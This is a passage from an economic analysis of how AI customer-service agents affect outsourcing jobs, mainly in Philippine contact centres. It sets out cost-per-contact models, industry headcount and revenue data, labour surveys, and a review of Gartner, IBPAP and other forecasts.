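Salesforce made a deeper cut, from 9,000 support staff to about 5,000, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a podcast in September 2025. He said AI agents now handled about half of customer conversations. The company said it had stopped replacing support engineers who left and had moved hundreds of others into different jobs. A 44% cut is roughly what one would expect if AI did half of the work. But Salesforce sells the same AI agent to other companies, so it had a strong commercial reason to credit AI for the cut.

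In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that a voice bot would replace 45 customer-service jobs. According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. After pressure from the Finance Sector Union, the bank withdrew the cuts in August and told Information Age that its decision had been wrong. It also conceded that calls had been rising, according to Lee's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. In a statement published by the Cootamundra Herald, the bank apologised to the employees and said it "should have been more thorough".

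Even the bank's original figure of 2,000 calls a week did not justify 45 redundancies, since it works out to about nine calls per person each working day. A worker who takes 10,000 calls a year handles about 200 a week, so the bot would have replaced about ten people.

A larger phone deployment followed in 2026. In April, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 and said it already ran phone sales and support for Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service. The Daily Pac's *xAI Launches grok-voice-think-fast-1.0* (2026) reports that a single agent uses 28 tools and resolves 70% of support inquiries with no person involved. One in five callers who ask about buying the service buys it during the call. These are xAI's own figures, and it is unclear whether the 70% excludes callers who hung up. But the agent takes real phone calls, which voice models were failing at in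 tests eight months earlier.

### When an AI agent costs less than a person

A client that lets an AI agent try every contact first, and passes the failures to a person, pays on average

c_A + (1 − r)c_H + eX

per contact. Here c_A is the cost of the AI attempt, r is the resolution rate and c_H is the cost of a contact that a person handles. The last term is the cost of mistakes: e is the share of contacts in which the AI makes a costly error, such as refunding the wrong customer, and X is the average cost of such an error. If people make similar errors, e should include only the extra ones.

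The AI agent saves money if this total is less than c_H, which is true when r is greater than (c_A + eX)/c_H. The table shows the result for illustrative figures of $1 per AI attempt, a 50% resolution rate, and errors in 3% of contacts at $20 per error.

| | Offshore worker | Domestic worker |
|---|---|---|
| Person handles every contact | $4.00 | $10.00 |
| AI attempt | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Person handles the other half | $2.00 | $5.00 |
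| Errors | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Total with AI first | $3.60 | $6.60 |
| Saving | 10% | 34% |
| Resolution rate needed to break even | 40% | 16% |

The offshore saving could easily disappear. If the true resolution rate is 40%, because the reported 50% includes people who gave up and called back, the total rises to $4, which eliminates the saving. The same happens if errors occur in 5% of contacts instead of 3%. The domestic client would still save 24% in the first case and 30% in the second. This may be why companies with expensive staff can afford to adopt AI agents that do not work very well.

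Actual prices suggest that $1 is a reasonable figure for c_A. In 2024, Yao and colleagues paid $0.38 in model fees per shop task with GPT-4o. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Retail* reports that a full run of the shop test in early 2025 cost $45.89 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about $0.40 per task, with a 72% success rate. A run with GPT-4.5 cost $1,135, or nearly $10 per task, and scored slightly lower.

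Companies that buy a finished service pay more than the fees for the underlying AI model. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, launched its AI agent in 2023 at $0.99 per resolved contact, and Salesforce launched its own in 2024 at $2 per conversation. Under Intercom's pricing, the seller takes on some of the risk because the client pays nothing for a failed attempt, but both sides also have a reason to dispute what counts as "resolved".

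Artificial Analysis put the price of the most successful voice model in August 2026 at $4.80 an hour, and that of the runner-up at $10.75. At those prices, a ten-minute phone call would cost $0.80 to $1.80. The average Philippine outsourcing worker costs a client $20,100 a year, or roughly $10 for each paid hour, including the hours between calls. The most successful model thus costs about half as much per hour as a Philippine worker, not counting the cost of connecting it to the client's systems and checking its work.

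The human cost per contact varies more. A worker who costs $20,100 a year costs about $4 per contact when handling 5,000 long contacts a year, and $2.01 when handling 10,000 short ones. With the other figures unchanged, an AI agent would need to resolve 80% of the short contacts to pay for itself, or 50% if each AI attempt cost $0.40. Errors on simple contacts probably cost less, which would lower the required share further.

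Offshore labour can still compete with AI. In the example, a client with domestic staff would pay $4 a contact if it moved the work offshore, and $6.60 if it put an AI agent in front of its existing staff. An AI agent backed by offshore workers is the cheapest option. Once the resolution rate passes 76%, an AI agent backed by domestic staff also costs less than an all-human offshore team.

Low wages also slow adoption because they make the initial investment harder to recover. If connecting an AI agent to a company's systems costs $400,000, the client with domestic staff recovers the money after about 118,000 contacts, while the client with offshore staff needs a million.

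But low wages only delay automation. If the resolution rate in the example rises from 50% to 70%, the cost of using AI first, with offshore workers as backup, falls to $2.80 a contact. For an all-human service to compete again, the outsourcing firm would have to cut its price by about 43%, from $4 to less than $2.29.

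## How automation has affected outsourcing jobs so far

Philippine outsourcing firms were still adding workers in 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared, but at about half the earlier rate. AI may explain part of the slowdown, but lost contracts, cheaper rivals and American trade policy can also slow hiring, and annual headcounts don't separate these causes. Simple arithmetic helps show how large a loss AI could cause and how much of it growth could hide.

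### From contacts to jobs

The number of workers a contact centre needs depends on how many contacts reach a person, how long each one takes and how fast people work. Relative to the number before automation, it is

L/L0 = V(1 − a)m/(1 + g)

L0 and L are the number of workers before and after. V is the volume of contacts relative to the starting point, so 1.05 means growth of 5%. a is the share of all contacts that AI resolves, m is the average length of the remaining contacts relative to the old average, and g is the productivity gain from AI assistance. The formula assumes that workers' hours and the idle time between contacts stay the same.

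AI tends to handle the shorter contacts, so m is usually above 1. In the earlier example of four-minute and ten-minute contacts, the average rises from seven minutes to ten, which makes m about 1.43.

The table shows a centre with 1,000 workers. It uses a 40% resolution rate across all contacts and the 15% productivity gain from the study of the software company.

| | Multiply by | Workers needed |
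|---|---|---|
| Before AI | | 1,000 |
| AI agents resolve 40% of contacts | 0.60 | 600 |
| Remaining contacts take 30% longer | 1.30 | 780 |
| AI assistance raises output per hour by 15% | 1/1.15 | 678 |
| Contacts grow 5% a year for three years | 1.158 | 785 |

In this example, the centre therefore keeps 68% of its workers if the number of contacts stays the same, and 79% if it grows as assumed. With that growth, the workforce shrinks by 21% even though AI resolves 40% of contacts. To keep all 1,000 jobs, the number of contacts would have to rise by 47%, or about 14% a year for three years.

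The 15% figure is probably too high for simple customer service. If assistance saved only 1.1% of chat time, as it did at Alibaba, the centre would still need 893 workers after three years.

### Why cuts first appear as weaker hiring

A contact centre that goes from 1,000 workers to 785 in three years shrinks by just under 8% a year. It can do that without dismissing anyone, by not replacing everyone who leaves. At the 60% annual attrition that American industry estimates suggest, a centre of 1,000 has to hire 600 people a year to stay the same size, and about 520 to shrink by 8%. Even if only 20% of workers left each year, it could shrink by 8% by hiring about 120 people instead of 200.

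Salesforce did something similar when it stopped replacing support engineers who left. Hiring fewer people mostly hurts applicants, and the company has no layoff to announce. Hiring can also fall by a much larger percentage than employment. In the centre with 20% attrition, employment falls by 8% but hiring falls by almost 40%.

Attrition protects workers less when other jobs are scarce, because fewer people leave. It also doesn't help much when a client suddenly cancels a contract. The whole team on that account then has no work, and the outsourcing firm must find them another client or stop paying them.

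### Headcount and revenue in the Philippines

The table shows the industry's growth since 2022. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from The Philippine Star (2025), and those for 2025 come from IBPAP. The 2022 totals are calculated from the 2023 growth rates in Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox*.

| | Workers | Growth | Revenue | Growth | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.57 million | about 8% | $32.5 billion | | $20,700 |
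| 2023 | 1.70 million | 8.2% | $35.5 billion | 9.2% | $20,900 |
| 2024 | 1.82 million | 7% | $38 billion | 7% | $20,900 |
| 2025 | 1.89 million | 3.7% | $40.3 billion | about 6% | $21,300 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1.94 million | 2.6% | $42 billion | 4–5% | $21,600 |

Forecasts for 2026 vary. In January, IBPAP expected 1.97 million workers and $42 billion in revenue, according to the Manila Bulletin. By June, the contact-centre association was citing headcount growth of only 2.6% (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*), which would mean about 1.94 million workers. Nearshore Americas still puts growth at 3.6%.

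Reports of job growth in 2025 also differ, giving 3.7%, 4% or 4.4%, mostly because of rounding and timing. Near the end of the year, IBPAP said the industry had added around 80,000 workers and was on track for 1.9 million, according to the Daily Tribune (2026). That is an increase of 4.4% on 1.82 million, which IBPAP rounded to 4%. The later count was 1.89 million, roughly 70,000 more than in 2024, and Ayeng gives the growth rate as 3.7%. The revenue growth figures differ for the same reason, since $40 billion is 5% more than $38 billion and $40.3 billion is 6% more.

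Hiring slowed sharply by any of these figures. Sales growth also slowed, from 9.2% in 2023 to about 6% in 2025, so weaker demand could explain much of the hiring slowdown. But headcount growth slowed more than sales growth. Nearshore Americas attributes the gap mainly to automation and to clients paying for results instead of hours.

The revenue figures only weakly support that explanation. Revenue per worker rose just 3% in three years, before adjusting for inflation. One might expect a larger increase if AI had made each worker much more productive. But a client with an hourly contract pays the same for a worker who handles 12 contacts an hour as for one who handles ten. Under those contracts, higher productivity would mean clients buy fewer hours, so revenue and headcount would both grow more slowly.

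Most of the AI that Philippine contact centres had adopted by 2025 probably assisted workers. In the association's survey of executives, generative AI was the most widely adopted technology, followed by data analytics, chatbots and then AI agents, according to Ayeng. The executives ranked AI third among their sources of growth, behind both additional work from existing clients and work from new ones.

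### Headcounts at the large companies

Company headcounts are harder to interpret than national ones. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, reported that its workforce fell from about 613,000 in June 2025 to about 593,000 in September. The company had announced cuts that summer, and its chief executive, K. Krithivasan, attributed them to a skills mismatch rather than AI. Some of the lost work may also have gone to capability centres in India.

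Teleperformance and Concentrix, the two largest contact-centre companies, each had more than 400,000 employees worldwide in 2024. Both had bought a big competitor the year before, which raised their headcounts without creating any jobs. A worldwide headcount can also stay level while a company closes a site in one country and opens one in another. Nearshore Americas reports that Concentrix has announced a new site in Quezon City, in Metro Manila, that is expected to create 4,000 jobs. Omega Healthcare, which does billing and other office work for American hospitals, plans to double its Philippine staff to 5,000 by the end of 2026. These announcements show that some clients are still sending work to the Philippines, but not how many jobs other clients have cut.

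### Floating status

Philippine companies rarely announce layoffs, partly because this can attract regulators' attention. When a client leaves, they can instead use a rule dating from 1974 to put workers on "floating status", suspending them without pay for up to six months while they remain employees. The employer is then supposed to give them work again or formally end their employment.

The rule makes some sense for an outsourcing firm that loses one client and expects to sign another, but for the worker it can amount to a dismissal delayed by six months. Workers who cannot wait that long have to resign and find another job, and the firm then records a resignation.

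Labour unions say thousands of outsourcing workers are on floating status. In the largest case that Nearshore Americas reports, the American outsourcing company TTEC allegedly suspended at least 1,500 call-centre workers at several sites, including Cebu, Iloilo and Novaliches in Metro Manila. Dozens of former employees complained to the Department of Labor, alleging that they lost their jobs because the American telecoms company Verizon had ended its contract with TTEC. About 400 workers at the Indian company Wipro's site in Cebu also went on floating status in late 2025, allegedly for poor performance.

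These are allegations, and even if they are all true, neither case is clear evidence of automation. Verizon could have ended a contract because it had automated the calls, found a cheaper supplier or brought the work back to the United States. The numbers are also small, since 1,900 people are only 0.1% of a workforce of 1.89 million. But workers on floating status are still legally employed, so an annual headcount may include people who have had no work or pay for months.

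### Other reasons for job losses

The formula for L/L0 helps separate the causes. AI agents raise a and m, and AI assistance raises g. A lost contract, a cheaper competitor or an American restriction on offshoring lowers V, the number of contacts that reach the country. The result for a worker in Cebu may be the same, but a government would need different policies for each cause.

IBPAP cut its 2028 targets in July 2026, citing rapid adoption of AI and stronger global competition, according to BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026). In The Straits Times, Punongbayan adds US policy as a third cause. American lawmakers have proposed a Keep Call Centers in America bill, and the US telecoms regulator has proposed rules to bring calls back onshore, so clients might postpone expansion in the Philippines before any of these measures take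 effect. He also argues that the old jobs target was so ambitious that lowering it is partly a correction, not proof of a shock from AI.

Clients' records would distinguish these causes better than national totals can. If a bank gets as many customer contacts as before but buys fewer hours of human work everywhere, automation is the likely reason. If it buys fewer hours in Manila and more in Bogotá, it has found a cheaper or more convenient supplier. If the hours move to Texas, trade policy may be the reason, although AI can make such a move affordable by reducing how many American workers the bank needs.

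### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed evidence on AI and hiring comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, using an AI model's ratings of how much of each job a language model could do or help with.

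Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the three least exposed. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

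The shortfall came from weaker hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell at least as much as in other jobs. This pattern is consistent with employers shrinking by not replacing people who leave.

The economists also used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed whole tasks to Claude, but not in those where they mostly worked with it. This is consistent with AI agents reducing employment more than AI assistance does, although the Claude users in an occupation may not be typical of its workers.

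Offshoring could produce a similar pattern, since American companies may be sending entry-level office jobs to Manila or Bengaluru. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower employment growth for young workers even in AI-exposed jobs that are hard to do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist.

The economists do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, and comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cut the difference between the most and least exposed jobs from 18 percentage points to 9. One possible explanation is that something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Another is that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect.

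Exposed jobs and other jobs also followed different trends before ChatGPT. Exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic and then fell back. By late 2022, their position relative to other jobs was about the same as in 2018–19, but it kept falling for more than three years. A return to normal after the pandemic would explain the decline up to late 2022 but not the decline after that.

The most serious problem may be that the sample is drawn from ADP's clients, which are larger than the average American firm. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs for young workers was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was not statistically significant. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differed mainly on education, health and public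 administration. The finding is therefore more convincing for office work, which is the work that companies outsource, than for the economy as a whole.

Employment in the American occupations most exposed to AI has grown more slowly than in the least exposed, but it has not generally fallen. In July 2026 it was 0.1% higher than a year earlier, compared with 1.1% growth in the least exposed occupations, according to Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*.

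### National surveys in the United States

In June 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, found no connection between measures of AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to TechInformed. It also found that the mix of occupations was not changing in a way that clearly matched the arrival of AI.

The Budget Lab uses the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. According to Fortune (2026), which described an earlier edition, the lab tracks how the mix of jobs people hold changes over time and how long people from exposed jobs stay unemployed. Widespread displacement should make the mix change faster and keep those people unemployed longer.

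This method suits a large shock that affects everyone, but it could easily miss the fall in young workers' employment in the payroll data. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in employment among those exposed young workers would lower total employment by at most 0.6%. If employers hired older people instead, the mix of occupations might not change. The Current Population Survey also interviews too few people to give reliable figures for one age group in one occupation. The Yale and Stanford findings are therefore compatible.

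Unemployment figures have a similar weakness, but they limit how large the effect can be. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of American workers and by 0.85 points for the least exposed, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees, even when they counted those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This result is harder to reconcile with the payroll study. Graduates may be taking jobs in less exposed occupations, or the payroll sample may exaggerate the problem.

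California now tracks claims for unemployment benefits by the claimant's former occupation. TechInformed reports that through May 2026 the state found no statewide surge in claims from workers in jobs exposed to AI, although claims from college-educated workers in those jobs had risen. To test the tracker, researchers studied six large employers that had announced layoffs because of AI, and estimated that 58% of the affected workers claimed benefits within ten weeks. The tracker can therefore detect layoffs, but not weaker hiring, because people who have never had a job usually cannot claim.

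### The ILO's review of the evidence

In a review for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026) found little evidence of large-scale job losses from generative AI, but early signs of weaker demand for beginners and routine work. Their review, *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, draws on experiments, company data, studies of freelance websites, and surveys of workers and firms from several countries.

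The strongest evidence against large job losses comes from Danish records, which cover the whole labour market and show practically no effect of AI on earnings, hours or jobs through 2024. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, about 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

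On freelance websites, by contrast, demand for routine writing and translation fell significantly after generative AI spread, and less experienced freelancers lost work in tasks exposed to AI. Merola and colleagues point out that clients can replace freelancers task by task, which is much easier than reorganising employees' jobs. Outsourcing lies between freelancing and direct employment. The client has no employees to dismiss and can buy fewer hours when a contract comes up for renewal, so outsourced workers may be more vulnerable than Danish office staff.

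The review provides little evidence about that possibility. The new surveys it draws on come mostly from rich countries, and none is from India or the Philippines. Much of the research also predates AI agents that can handle a phone call, which improved greatly during 2026. Because the review summarizes studies with different methods, it cannot provide a single estimate of jobs lost. It covers an older version of the payroll study, which found a 16% decline, and criticism that the decline began before ChatGPT and coincided with rising interest rates. The August 2026 version found that adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates made almost no difference.

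The ILO brief *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026) estimates that nearly 80 million people in Southeast Asia, or 22.9% of the region's workers, are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3% are in those with the highest exposure. Its title describes the disruption so far as "limited". But Philippine contact centres employ well under 1% of the region's workers, so they could see a great deal of disruption without much effect on the regional average.

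### Does growth mean that AI has not replaced workers?

Haidee Enriquez, president of the Philippine contact-centre association, said job growth in 2025 "counters the common notion that AI brings about job displacement", Ayeng reports. Punongbayan replies in The Straits Times that firms can cut some jobs while adding others, and that hiring might have been stronger without AI.

Headcount growth alone does not show whether AI has saved labour. The 3.7% growth could mean that the volume of work rose by 3.7% and AI saved no labour, or that the volume rose by 10% and AI saved about 6% of the labour. In the second case, the industry would have had around 115,000 more workers without AI.

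The second case requires demand to have grown faster than the industry's revenue did in 2023, its best recent year. A more modest assumption is that headcount would have kept growing at 7%, as in 2024, which would have given the Philippines about 60,000 more outsourcing workers at the end of 2025 than it had. In contact centres, revenue rose by 6.9% and headcount by about 4%. If headcount had grown as fast as revenue, they would have employed about 50,000 more people.

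Neither figure isolates the effect of AI. Higher prices could explain the whole gap between revenue and headcount, and competition or American politics could explain much of the slowdown. But clients may have bought fewer hours because of AI, which would have reduced both revenue and jobs and made the second figure too low. A loss of several tens of thousands of potential jobs by the end of 2025, or perhaps 3% of the workforce, is plausible. A loss of several hundred thousand would be plausible only if demand was growing far faster than anyone in the industry reported.

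Enriquez's argument is therefore good evidence against mass displacement up to 2025, but not against displacement in general. It is weak evidence about 2026 because the best AI phone agents improved so much after the 2025 count. The number of beginners that contact centres hire would be a better early warning than total headcount, since firms with high attrition can cut hiring substantially before headcount begins to fall.

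## How fast the work could go: limits on adoption, and forecasts

AI phone agents improved greatly during 2026, but they eliminate jobs only after companies install them, send customers to them and buy fewer hours of human work. Surveys of customer-service managers suggest that most companies have installed AI agents but few have cut staff because of them.

### How many companies use AI agents

General surveys of AI use are a poor guide to AI's effect on outsourced jobs. About 70% of firms in the executive survey the ILO reviewed used AI, but at some of them employees could just be using it to draft emails.

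The share of organisations using AI agents in customer service rose from 39% in 2025 to 66% in 2026, according to the newest figures, which come from a Salesforce survey of 3,075 customer-service professionals worldwide (Futurum Group, *Has Agentic AI in Customer Service Finally Delivered on Its Promise?*). Salesforce sells AI agents, and an organisation counts as a user whether its agent handles 1% of contacts or half of them. AI assistance spread earlier. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) expected 73% of customer-service organisations to have it by the end of 2025.

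Far fewer organisations have cut staff. In a Gartner survey of 275 service leaders in the summer of 2026, 21% said they had reduced the number of human workers because of AI (Gibson, 2026, *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*). The share was 20% when Gartner (2025) surveyed a similar group in October 2025, so it barely changed while the use of AI agents was apparently growing fast.

The organisations that made cuts reduced their workforce by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. If the others cut nobody, the average reduction across all the organisations was about 3.5%, or a little over 2% a year. Job losses at outsourcing firms could be larger, because client companies may not count those firms' workers in their headcount.

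Few companies have made the money they hoped for from AI. *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of the same 275 leaders had achieved the return they expected. In a Gartner (2026) survey, 24% of service leaders could show positive financial returns across their AI projects. Salesforce's survey found that 70% of organisations with AI agents saw "measurable value" within 60 days, but faster replies could count as value without saving any money.

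### What slows adoption

Outsourcing contracts commonly last three to five years, and many commit the client to a minimum number of seats. If every contract lasted three years and a third of them ended each year, an AI agent that became good enough in January 2027 would not reach the last third of contracts until 2029. Clients can renegotiate early or cut their orders to the minimum, so contracts only delay the loss of work.

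Old software is another obstacle. An AI agent needs a tool for every action it takes, but a bank's card system may have only the screens its employees use and no way to connect a tool. Gartner (2022) put the cost of integration at $1,000 to $1,500 per agent, warned that complex rollouts could take several years, and expected centres with at least 2,500 workers to adopt AI first. A company's records also have to be in order. An experienced worker knows which of two contradictory refund policies is out of date, but an AI agent may follow the wrong one. In a Salesforce survey, 72% of service operations staff called data readiness a major obstacle to AI, compared with 59% of service leaders. AI models can now write much of the connecting code, so integration is probably getting easier faster than bad records are being fixed.

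Privacy law adds more steps. The European Union's data-protection law requires an outsourcing firm to get its client's authorisation before passing customers' data to another processor, such as an AI vendor. It also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, such as refusing a loan.

Companies are also liable for what their AI agents tell customers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answer. The award was only about C$800, but an AI agent can repeat a mistake with thousands of customers before anyone notices.

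Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers early in the year, and 87% said companies that use generative AI must let customers reach a person, although half said AI made service easier. Offering this option costs a company little if few customers use it. But Gartner (2026) predicts that laws guaranteeing access to a person will increase the volume of human-assisted service by 30% by 2028. This prediction depends on laws that most countries have not passed. If an AI agent had been resolving 50 of every 100 contacts, a 30% increase would leave people handling 65 instead of 50, and the agent's resolution rate would fall to 35%.

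Customers can also bypass a company's AI agent by asking ChatGPT or a similar tool. In the same customer survey, people were about three times as likely to have used one of these tools as a company's own chatbot for their latest service problem. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not changed since 2022. A customer who learns from ChatGPT how to reset a router does not call, so a contact centre can lose work even if its client has not adopted AI.

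AI could also increase the number of customer service requests. Gartner's *Customer Service Leaders Should Strategically Integrate Agentic AI to Enhance Efficiency* (2025) predicts that AI agents acting for customers will start half of all service requests by 2030, and that total volume will probably rise. Most people don't dispute small charges because it takes an hour by phone, but an AI agent could dispute every one. Companies would presumably use AI to answer many of these requests, so the extra volume might create few jobs.

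### What speeds it up

In a survey by Gartner (2026), 91% of service leaders said senior executives were pressing them to adopt AI. Much of the money for it seems to be coming out of wages. Gartner (2026) found that service departments' AI spending had risen by 38% while their total budgets had grown by 2%, and that leaders were moving money away from labour and overheads. Gartner's survey of returns found that AI took a median of 12% of service budgets in 2025. If a department with that share raised its AI spending by 38% while its total budget grew by 2%, it would have about 3% less to spend on everything else. That is close to the average staff reduction of 3.5%, although the figures come from different surveys.

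High attrition lets companies shrink without paying severance or attracting bad publicity. Gartner (2026) reports that in late 2025, 63% of service leaders were reducing frontline staff gradually through attrition, while 31% had made or planned layoffs because of AI. According to Gibson, 45% had a hiring freeze by the summer of 2026 and 20% were using forced cuts. A freeze reduces headcount slowly, so the share that had reduced headcount by then, 21%, may understate the reductions companies had already decided on.

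Competition from companies that sell AI agents could also push outsourcing firms into outcome contracts. Sierra and Intercom have no call-centre seats to fill, so automation costs them no revenue. An outsourcing firm would rather lose some of the seats on an account than lose the whole account to an AI company that charges per resolved contact.

Clients may also take the work back. Gartner expects tools that let employees build AI agents without writing code to become much more valuable within two years. A client that needs 1,000 people to answer its phones has good reason to use an outsourcing firm. If AI cuts the number to 200, the client might hire them itself, at home or in its own capability centre. The outsourcing firm would then lose all 1,000 jobs, even though AI replaced only 800.

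### Forecasts for the Philippines and India

In July 2026, IBPAP (2026) projected that the Philippine industry would have between 1.85 and 2.14 million full-time workers in 2028, and revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion. Its previous targets, from 2022, were 2.5 million workers and $59 billion. Philstar's *IT-BPM revenue to double by 2028* lists the factors on which IBPAP said the old targets depended, including the world economy, demand for outsourcing, hybrid work, skilled recruits and government policy. The list did not include AI, and IBPAP published the targets shortly before ChatGPT came out.

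The bottom of the new range is 2.6% below the 1.9 million workers the industry had in 2025. In The Straits Times, Punongbayan calculates that reaching the top would take growth of roughly 4% a year, close to the 2025 rate, whereas the old target would have taken 9.6%.

IBPAP cut its revenue and jobs targets by almost the same proportion, 14% at the top of the range and about 26% at the bottom. Revenue per worker in 2028 is therefore about $23,500 at either end of the range, almost the same as the 2022 roadmap implied. If IBPAP now expected Filipino firms to keep their revenue while AI did more of the work, that figure should have gone up. The new targets look more like a forecast of lost business, but automation could produce the same pattern under hourly contracts, because firms would bill for fewer hours as they needed fewer workers.

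IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, said the downside scenario, at the bottom of the range, took account of policies that discourage investors, the supply of talent, infrastructure and the difficulty of doing business, according to BusinessWorld. It is therefore not a worst case for AI. IBPAP did not give a resolution rate for either scenario in its announcement. The association expects 1.96 million workers at the end of 2026 and 1.99 million a year later, so the total would be 1.85 million in 2028 only if 2027 fell short of that forecast or the workforce shrank by 7% in one year.

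NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank, warned of a larger loss in its October 2025 *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*. It said employment in technology services could fall from 7.5–8 million in 2023 to about 6 million in 2031, or roughly 3% a year, if the country carried on as usual. (This is a broader count than Nasscom's 5.95 million.) NITI Aayog suggested that India could instead create up to 4 million jobs in five years with a national programme to train and attract AI specialists. It was arguing for that programme, so the two figures are better read as part of its case than as equally likely outcomes.

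### Gartner's changing predictions

Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2029 AI agents would resolve 80% of common customer-service issues without a person and cut operating costs by 30%. This forecast covers only common issues. If those make up three quarters of all contacts and agents resolve none of the rest, the overall resolution rate would be 60%.

Gartner later put more emphasis on the limits. Gartner (2025) predicted in September that none of the 500 largest American companies would eliminate human customer service by 2028, and that half of the organisations expecting large staff cuts would drop those plans by 2027. Gartner (2026) predicted in February that half of the companies that had blamed AI for staff cuts would rehire by 2027, under different job titles. These predictions are consistent with the 80% forecast, since a company can automate most simple requests and still need people.

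The rehiring prediction may well come true. In the summer survey, 7% of leaders said they had already rehired people after earlier cuts. If all of them were among the 21% that had cut staff because of AI, a third of those organisations had rehired people. But a company that dismisses 500 workers and rehires 20 would count as having rehired. A newer forecast from Gartner (2026) is more informative about jobs because it counts employees rather than organisations. It predicts that companies will rehire 30% of the workers they replaced with AI by 2029, which implies that 70% will not get their jobs back. Any rehiring might also happen in a different country.

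Gartner also predicts that an AI resolution will cost more than $3 by 2030, which is more than many offshore workers cost per resolution. It expects data centres to become more expensive, AI vendors to stop subsidising prices and companies to attempt harder cases. At $3, AI would be cheaper than the $4 offshore contact in the earlier example, before counting the cost of errors, but more expensive than a simple $2 contact. But the price of AI at a given level of quality has been falling quickly, and that trend would have to reverse sharply for the forecast to be right.

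The analyst firm Cavell forecasts that the number of human contact-centre workers worldwide will rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, according to *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026). Cavell estimates that the total would be about 1.9 million higher without automation, which means automation would cut growth by more than half, from about 5% a year to 2.4%. Even if the worldwide total rises, the Philippines could lose jobs to cheaper countries.

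### How older forecasts turned out

In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22–29% of American jobs were or would become "offshorable" within a decade or two, meaning that they could move overseas. He did not predict how many would. In 2019 the economist Adam Ozimek checked 26 occupations that Blinder had rated highly offshorable. Fifteen had gained jobs, and the other eleven had lost fewer than 200,000 in total over ten years. Much of the work that could be done from anywhere had moved to Americans' homes instead of overseas.

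A 2016 ILO study put 89% of employees in Philippine outsourcing at high risk of automation within a decade or two. The country's call-centre employment nearly doubled from 2016 to 2025. The study assessed whether machines might become able to do each occupation's tasks, and took little account of cost, contracts or rising demand. Its forecast could still prove right, since the two decades run to 2036.

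HfS Research, which advises on outsourcing, predicted in 2016 that automation would eliminate 640,000 low-skilled jobs in Indian IT services by 2021, and that new skilled jobs would make up for only part of the loss. Total employment in the industry instead rose from about 3.7 million to 4.5 million, by Nasscom's count. Some low-skilled jobs may have disappeared, but demand grew much faster than HfS expected, partly because of the pandemic.

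IBPAP has lowered its targets because of automation before. In 2019 it cut its employment forecast for 2022 to between 1.42 and 1.57 million workers, according to BusinessWorld's *Outsourcing industry tempers goals*. Everest Group, the consultancy that prepared the forecast, expected automation to make revenue grow faster than headcount. In 2022 the industry employed about 1.57 million workers, the top of the range, and its revenue of $32.5 billion was slightly above forecast.

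In 2022, Gartner forecast that conversational AI would save contact centres $80 billion in labour costs in 2026 and automate one in ten interactions, up from 1.6%. The saving looks implausibly high. If automating a tenth of interactions saved $80 billion, the total wage bill would be $800 billion, or about $47,000 for each of the 17 million contact-centre workers Gartner counted. Many of them work in countries such as the Philippines and earn a fraction of that. Gartner also counted savings from partly automated calls, but these would have to be very large to account for the difference. The forecast share of automated interactions, however, seems low, at least for companies that use AI agents heavily.

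Most of these forecasts overestimated job losses because they assumed that work would disappear once it was technically possible to move or automate it. Their errors are a good reason to doubt a similar forecast today, but weaker evidence that the jobs are safe, because the best AI agents can now hold a phone conversation, which the software available in 2016 could not do.

### The case for rapid loss and the case for slow change

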